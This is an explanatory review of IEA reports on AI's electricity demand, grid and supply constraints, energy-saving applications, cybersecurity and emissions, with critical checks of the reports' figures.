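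AI makes a data centre's power demand harder to meet. Thousands of chips work in step, computing and then pausing to exchange data, so their power use rises and falls together. One block of training servers went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine of the type common at these sites needs about a minute to change its output by half its capacity. Batteries and capacitors (which store small amounts of energy and release them almost instantly) have to absorb the difference. Spencer and Singh expect onsite battery storage, excluding the short-lived backup units that data centres already have, to grow from about 5 GW to between 20 and 25 GW by 2030.

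The same batteries could make it easier to connect data centres to the grid. Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA calculated that the existing American system could take up to 70 GW of new data centres if they reduced their demand on the grid for 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year. That would cover all the commercial data centres the Base Case adds in the country by 2035. The grid could usually still supply more than half their power in those hours, so they would not have to shut down. Over a year, they would have to get elsewhere or do without only 0.3% of their electricity.

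This is the most encouraging number in either report, but the IEA counted a data centre as feasible if it did not raise the whole system's peak demand. That is weak evidence that the line to a particular site has room. There are also commercial obstacles. A colocation company often cannot see which of its tenants' tasks could wait, and its contracts may impose penalties for interruptions. Installing extra AI servers so that work can be moved to another hour would cost around $700 for each megawatt-hour shifted. A battery that runs on most days can shift the same amount for under $100, so batteries will probably provide much of the flexibility.

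### Electricity prices

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills. Much of the cost of an electricity system is fixed, so a large customer that draws power steadily helps to pay for existing lines and plants. But if the system is short of capacity, it has to run more expensive plants and build new ones to supply that customer. Data centres also tend to reserve larger connections than they use, which leaves the network with equipment that brings in little revenue.

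Spencer and Singh found no clear relationship between changes in retail electricity prices and changes in electricity demand from 2019 to 2024 across American states, European countries and parts of Asia. This is weak evidence that data centres are harmless, because the comparison does not account for fuel prices, taxes or the 2022 energy crisis, and a state average can hide a sharp local increase.

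The clearest warning comes from PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes northern Virginia. Power stations bid in PJM's auctions to be available in a future year, and the price reached the regulatory cap in the two most recent auctions that Spencer and Singh cover. PJM's independent market monitor named forecast data-centre demand as a key reason, though delays in connecting new power stations and changes to the auction's rules also contributed. The forecasts may include projects that developers have proposed in several places at once, so customers can end up paying more because of data centres that are never built. In Texas, by contrast, futures prices for electricity in March 2026 were roughly flat to 2030, which suggests that traders expected new supply to keep up with demand.

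### Memory chips and gallium

Until at least late 2027, the supply of memory chips, rather than power, may be the main limit on how fast companies can add AI servers. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes three times as much silicon wafer to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023, and by 2027 they will have more than 1,000. Memory manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks between late 2024 and late 2025, and a new factory takes around two years to open. The conflict in the Middle East has also caused a shortage of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before attacks damaged its plants.

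Gallium is a longer-term concern. Chip makers use gallium nitride in components that convert electricity from one voltage to another with little waste, and the newest AI racks need many such conversions in a small space. China refines about 99% of the world's gallium. The IEA estimates that data centres' demand in 2030 could exceed 10% of today's supply. A supply interruption would probably hurt the newest designs most, since older ones can use silicon components, which waste more electricity. China also has about 99% of manufacturing capacity for the type of battery most common in grid storage.

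### Does power limit AI?

Both sides of the argument about AI scaling (making models more capable by using more computing power) can cite the IEA. Those who think electricity will slow AI down point to the projected doubling of data centre electricity demand by 2030, the queues for grid connections and the 20% of planned data centre projects at risk of delay. Their opponents reply that data centres will still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

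The 3% figure is good evidence against the claim that the world cannot generate enough electricity. In the Base Case, data centres account for about a tenth of the growth in electricity demand, so power companies have to add nine times as much for everyone else. But the world total has almost no bearing on whether a company can get perhaps 1 GW at one site by a certain date. A company waiting for a transformer in Virginia cannot use spare electricity in Norway. It can move, build its own power plant or accept a connection that the grid operator may interrupt. Each option adds delay or expense, though the expense is usually small compared with the price of the chips.

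The IEA's cases cannot settle whether power limits AI. The model starts from forecasts of server shipments, so its result of 945 TWh is not evidence that the electricity will be available. The other cases do not isolate the effect of power either, because each changes several assumptions at once. A proper test would hold demand for AI constant and restrict only the supply of electricity. Records of finished servers sitting idle for lack of power would also help, but companies have little reason to publish them.

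Electricity use is also an imperfect measure of AI progress. If chips keep improving by about 35% a year in computing per watt, a company with a fixed power supply could do four or five times as much computing after five years by replacing its chips. Better algorithms would add to that. A power shortage would therefore slow growth in computing but not stop it. The evidence in the two reports fits this kind of constraint, which is severe in crowded regions and may matter more once memory factories catch up.

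### Advice to governments

In 2025 the IEA gave governments three "pillars" for planning: find a suitable mix of energy sources, invest faster in grids while making data centres more efficient and flexible, and get policymakers, technology companies and the energy industry to talk to each other. Few governments would disagree with this advice, but it gave them little to act on.

The 2026 principles are more specific. Spencer and Singh advise governments to manage the queue of projects actively, with stricter tests of whether a developer is ready to build, and to decide who pays for upgrades. They also want grid operators to offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand at peak times. (A further principle concerns the energy industry's own use of AI.)

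Many authorities have moved in this direction. Regulators or utilities in 24 American states have approved or proposed special terms for large users, such as deposits, minimum payments for up to 20 years and fees for leaving early. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to locate alongside new generation, and Singapore has invited bids for 200 megawatts of data centres after a pause that began in 2019. Protection for households is less consistent, and legislators in Georgia dropped a bill that would have barred utilities from passing data-centre costs on to other customers. Several of these efforts began before the IEA gave its advice, and local complaints about bills and queues have probably influenced them more.

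The IEA's *Powering Artificial Intelligence*, a separate report, was online by early November 2026. Later that month, the agency warned in its World Energy Outlook that the surge in data-centre investment was pushing grids towards their limits, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Demand is so concentrated, according to the article, that fewer than 100 projects would need as much power as the United Kingdom uses at its peak.

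## What AI could do to energy use, security and emissions

People can also use AI to save energy or to get more out of existing power lines and plants. The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case estimates the effect in 2035 if applications that companies already use spread across whole industries. The case assumes that most of today's obstacles, such as missing data and a lack of common technical standards, disappear. It leaves out future inventions and rebound effects, in which people use a service more because it has become cheaper or easier.

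### Power lines

Current heats a power line, and a line that gets too hot can sag dangerously. Grid companies therefore usually set a fixed limit that is safe in hot, still weather, although the line could carry more when it is cold or windy. With dynamic line rating, sensors measure conditions and software adjusts the limit. Lines can typically carry 20 to 30% more than their fixed limit for about 90% of the year, according to the IEA. The agency estimates that dynamic line rating could add 115 to 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide, at a fraction of the $35 to $52 billion that equivalent new lines would cost. The American utility PPL saved $65 million in one year by avoiding congestion on a single line.

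The IEA's summary gives only the top of the range and compares it with the smaller growth in data centres' power load to 2030. Installed data-centre capacity grows by about 129 GW in that period, which is more than the bottom of the range. The comparison is also loose, because extra line capacity helps only where a line is the bottleneck, and a data centre also needs power on hot, still days, when a line's safe limit can fall below its fixed limit.

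AI also plays a smaller part than the summary suggests. The IEA acknowledges that grid companies can use dynamic line rating without AI. AI helps operators decide how best to use the extra capacity, for example to avoid switching off wind farms when lines are full.

### Outages

When a power line fails, the grid company has to detect the fault, locate it and repair it. Sensors and pattern-recognition software speed up the first two steps. In the IEA's example, a company detects a fault within seconds and traces it to a 100-metre section, so the repair crew can drive straight there.

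The agency says this shortens outages by 30 to 50%. It cites no source, but the range is plausible where faults are hard to find. If a crew spends an hour looking for a fault and 90 minutes repairing it, knowing the location at once shortens the outage by 40%. The reduction would be much smaller for a flooded substation, where the repair takes most of the time.

Grid operators are wary of relying on AI for real-time operations. The IEA surveyed operators from 13 countries and found that 23% used AI in real-time operations, 54% in planning the grid's development and nearly 70% in planning maintenance and operations. These percentages match three, seven and nine out of 13, so the agency probably had one answer per country. The operators' caution is reasonable because engineers have time to check a maintenance plan, while bad advice in a control room can cause a blackout. Operators must also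 document the reasons for certain decisions, and in 2025 the agency judged that AI systems could not provide adequate explanations for theirs.

### Buildings

An ordinary control system heats or cools a building according to fixed rules. An AI system learns how quickly the building warms and cools, forecasts the weather and the number of people inside, and adjusts the equipment in advance. A Swedish company that manages more than 600 schools installed a system that uses nearly 10,000 sensors and updates the settings every 15 minutes. The schools' electricity use fell by around 10%. At an office building in Singapore, an AI model found 23% savings in cooling energy using only the existing equipment.

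The IEA estimates that such controls could save more than 300 TWh of electricity in 2035, about 5% of what the world would use for heating and cooling and a quarter of what data centres use that year in the Base Case. If the typical saving is 10%, as in the schools, AI would have to control about half of all electric heating and cooling to save that much.

Offices, shops and public buildings in advanced economies and China account for most of the potential. More than half of commercial floor space in advanced economies already has automated controls, while few homes do. Even in commercial buildings, a landlord has little reason to pay for better controls if the tenants pay the electricity bill. The same systems could also shift demand to other hours, which the IEA estimates could provide more than 400 GW of flexible capacity, or about 10% of peak demand.

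### Oil, gas and the total saving

Oil and gas companies were among the first in the energy industry to use AI. It helps them interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill and predict when equipment will fail. With AI, Chevron can build a geological model of a reservoir in hours instead of months. The IEA estimates that AI could reduce the cost of developing and operating a new deepwater oil project, now about $25 a barrel, by up to 10%.

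AI can also help companies find methane leaks. Continuous monitoring at sites that inspectors now visit quarterly or less often would prevent nearly 2 million tonnes of methane emissions a year, which have the same warming effect as about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂). This reduction is less than 2% of methane emissions from fossil fuels.

Spencer and Singh estimate that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption (the energy that reaches users). That is about 3,600 TWh, three times what data centres use in the 2035 Base Case.

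Buildings would save only about 1 exajoule if the 2025 estimate still holds. Cars would save nearly 1.5 exajoules, mainly through software that makes driving more economical, and planes, ships and trains would save about the same amount in total. Most of the remaining savings would have to come from factories and lorries. The 2025 report assumes savings of 2 to 6% in energy-intensive industries, where software adjusts temperatures, fuel mixes and other settings. These estimates are based on case studies, which probably overrepresent successes, as the Observatory's collection does.

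### New battery materials

The IEA thinks faster innovation could be one of AI's most important long-term effects on energy. In battery research, for example, many companies want to replace the liquid electrolyte that carries ions between the electrodes of a lithium-ion battery with a solid. Researchers could never test all the possible compounds, but they can use a model trained on known materials to predict the properties of untested ones, rule out nearly all of them, and test the few that remain in the laboratory. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened more than 30 million materials this way in less than a week, then made the most promising ones. Combined with automated laboratories, AI could cut the time needed to identify and test a new material up to tenfold, to perhaps a few months.

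Turning the material into a product takes much longer. A manufacturer has to make tens of thousands of sample cells over several rounds of tests and get the defect rate below ten cells per million. A supply chain for a new type of battery can take up to a decade to build, and the car industry's final approval process can take another year. If finding a material takes five years and bringing it to market takes ten, using AI to make the first stage ten times faster cuts the total by 30%, from 15 years to 10.5.

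AI can speed up some of the later work too. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, uses it to check images from its production lines for defects. But as of April 2025, the IEA had found no major AI-driven breakthrough in battery materials that was backed by clear data.

Between 2020 and 2024, only about 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups went to firms offering AI-related products or services, compared with 7% in the life sciences. The IEA warns that this figure may understate how much energy start-ups use AI. Mitra Chem, for example, uses AI to develop battery materials but presents itself as a battery company.

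### Why energy companies use little AI

A lack of digital skills is the largest barrier, according to a survey of energy companies reported by Spencer and Singh. Fragmented data, worries about privacy and cybersecurity, and equipment that is not digital enough to supply data or receive commands also hold companies back. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and less than half of energy demand is in places with policies to promote AI in the energy sector. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow progress with the hundreds of billions of dollars technology companies spend on data centres each year.

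The survey may understate companies' reluctance to change, since managers can blame a skills shortage without criticising their own company's habits. One sign of this is that most grid operators have been slow to adopt dynamic line rating, even though it works, is cheap and needs little AI. The IEA blames a cautious culture and regulations that give grid companies little incentive to use existing lines better, and hiring more data scientists would not change those regulations.

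One of the 2026 report's three principles is that governments should remove barriers to AI in the energy sector. Spencer and Singh recommend policies on access to data, cybersecurity, skills and interoperability (the ability of different companies' systems to work together). Some of these aims conflict. Detailed grid data would help developers build better tools but could also help an attacker choose a target, so governments would have to decide what to publish and what to share only with approved users.

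### Cyberattacks and monitoring

The 2025 summary says that cyberattacks on energy utilities tripled in four years and became more sophisticated because of AI. The number comes from Check Point, which sells security software and counted more than 1,500 attacks a week on a typical gas or electricity utility in 2024. The IEA cites one of its own earlier publications for the comparison with 2020. At that rate, nearly all the attacks must fail or do little harm, so the count is a poor measure of the danger to utilities.

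The count is also weak evidence about AI. It starts in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. The IEA does cite evidence from Google that attackers use generative AI to research targets, write malicious code and avoid detection. But hackers did serious damage without such tools. A 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off power to 225,000 people, and a 2021 ransomware attack disrupted a pipeline system that supplies over 40% of the eastern United States' fuel.

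Defenders use AI to detect unusual network activity and respond faster. Spencer and Singh mention both uses and add that the growing number of connected devices gives attackers more ways in. Neither report measures whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

AI also helps utilities monitor their equipment. Vietnam's grid company uses drones, fixed cameras and AI to inspect its lines, which has cut an inspection from several hours to 20 minutes. The IEA's summary claims that satellites and sensors with AI can detect incidents in critical energy infrastructure 500 times faster than ground-based methods. The chapter behind it gives that figure for small satellites that detect fires. Early warning of a wildfire is valuable to a grid company, but the figure doesn't measure how fast a satellite would find a damaged transformer or a cut cable.

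### Emissions from data centres

The IEA estimates that generating electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions in 2024, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. The estimate covers all data-centre work, including work unrelated to AI. It excludes emissions from backup generators, making chips and constructing buildings.

| Estimate | Year | Million tonnes of CO₂ |
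| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | 2024 | 180 |
| Data centres, Base Case | 2035 | 300 |
| Data centres, Lift-Off Case (faster uptake of AI) | 2035 | 500 |
| Data centres, 2026 report | 2035 | about 350 |
| Possible cut from wide use of existing AI applications | 2035 | 1,400 |

In the Base Case, data centres use nearly three times as much electricity in 2035 as in 2024, but their emissions rise by only two-thirds because the electricity gets cleaner. If each kilowatt-hour caused as much CO₂ as in 2024, emissions would reach about 520 million tonnes in 2035. Spencer and Singh's higher figure, which would be about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions, probably reflects, at least in part, the additional gas plants that companies now plan for American data centres.

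*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the latest projection from the World Energy Outlook 2026. The 2025 report already expected a rise of almost 80% over the decade, so the headline does not necessarily mean the outlook has worsened. The small difference between the two figures means little because they may start from different years.

These are small shares of the world's emissions, but data centres are among the few sectors whose emissions grow through 2030, along with road transport and aviation. Emissions from most other sectors fall or stay roughly flat. In the Lift-Off Case, data centre emissions grow more than those of any other sector.

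### Could AI save more than it emits?

The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. It puts this at around 5% of energy-related emissions in the report's summary, but around 4% in the relevant chapter. The lower figure fits better, because 1.4 billion tonnes would be 5% only if total emissions fell to 28 billion tonnes, from almost 38 billion in 2024.

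The possible cut of 1.4 billion tonnes is nearly five times data centres' emissions in the Base Case. But the Base Case is a projection, while the cut depends on thousands of factories, transport companies and landlords adopting AI applications that most of them have not begun to use. The IEA says that nothing now under way would bring about adoption on that scale. It also says that the applications would have to reach about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry to cancel out data centres' Base Case emissions.

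The savings also need not come from the systems driving data-centre growth, because software that adjusts a cement kiln or a school's heating can be far smaller than a large language model. A government could therefore support these uses without accepting that every new AI data centre helps the climate.

The 1.4 billion tonnes leaves out changes in how companies run power plants. The IEA thinks AI could avoid another 850 million tonnes a year by making coal and gas plants more efficient. But in the same Widespread Adoption Case, AI extends power plants' lives by four years, which could postpone the retirement of 170 GW of coal plants. The agency counts the longer lives as a saving in investment. If all those coal plants were still running at half their capacity in 2035, they would emit about 700 million tonnes, although some of their output would replace power from other fossil-fuel plants.

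### Rebound effects and extra oil

The IEA discusses rebound effects separately and compares a low and a high case with the possible savings. It does not estimate an upper limit, and it concedes that rebound effects could cancel the savings. It cites a 2025 paper by Sasha Luccioni (one of the IEA's reviewers), Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford, who argue that efficiency gains in AI can lead to greater overall use.

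The IEA says self-driving cars could use over 20% less fuel than ordinary cars through smoother driving and better routes. If the saving were exactly 20% per kilometre, a 25% increase in the distance driven would cancel it. Car travel might grow that much if self-driving cars were cheap and drew passengers away from buses and trains.

The agency treats extra oil and gas use as another rebound effect. It calculates that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel of crude would lower fuel prices by 2 to 11%, depending on the region. Drivers use only 0.1 to 0.3% more fuel for each 1% fall in price. The extra emissions would equal those of 20 million cars. At 2 to 4 tonnes per car, that is 40 to 80 million tonnes a year, a small part of 1.4 billion tonnes.

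The $10 is only an illustration, and much larger than the $2.50 a barrel that AI might save on new deepwater projects. But a price calculation like this may miss the fields that better exploration could make worth developing. Once a company has paid for the wells and platforms, it has good reason to keep producing even if prices fall.

### Energy demand from economic growth

AI could also raise energy use by speeding up economic growth. Working with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, Spencer and Singh modelled how much AI might raise productivity task by task and how the extra output would affect energy demand. They found that world energy demand could be 1 to 4% higher in 2035 than without the AI boost, depending on how widely people use AI. Demand rises less than output because most of the growth is in knowledge-based services and rich countries,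 where an extra dollar of output needs relatively little energy.

This is about the same size as the 3% that AI applications might save. The two effects are also likely to rise together, because if companies adopt AI widely enough to save 13 exajoules, they will probably use it widely in the rest of their business, which would put growth nearer the top of the range. The net effect on energy use could then be close to zero, or even an increase. The effect on emissions depends mostly on where the energy comes from. Spencer and Singh find that energy policy and technology affect energy demand much more than AI-driven growth does.
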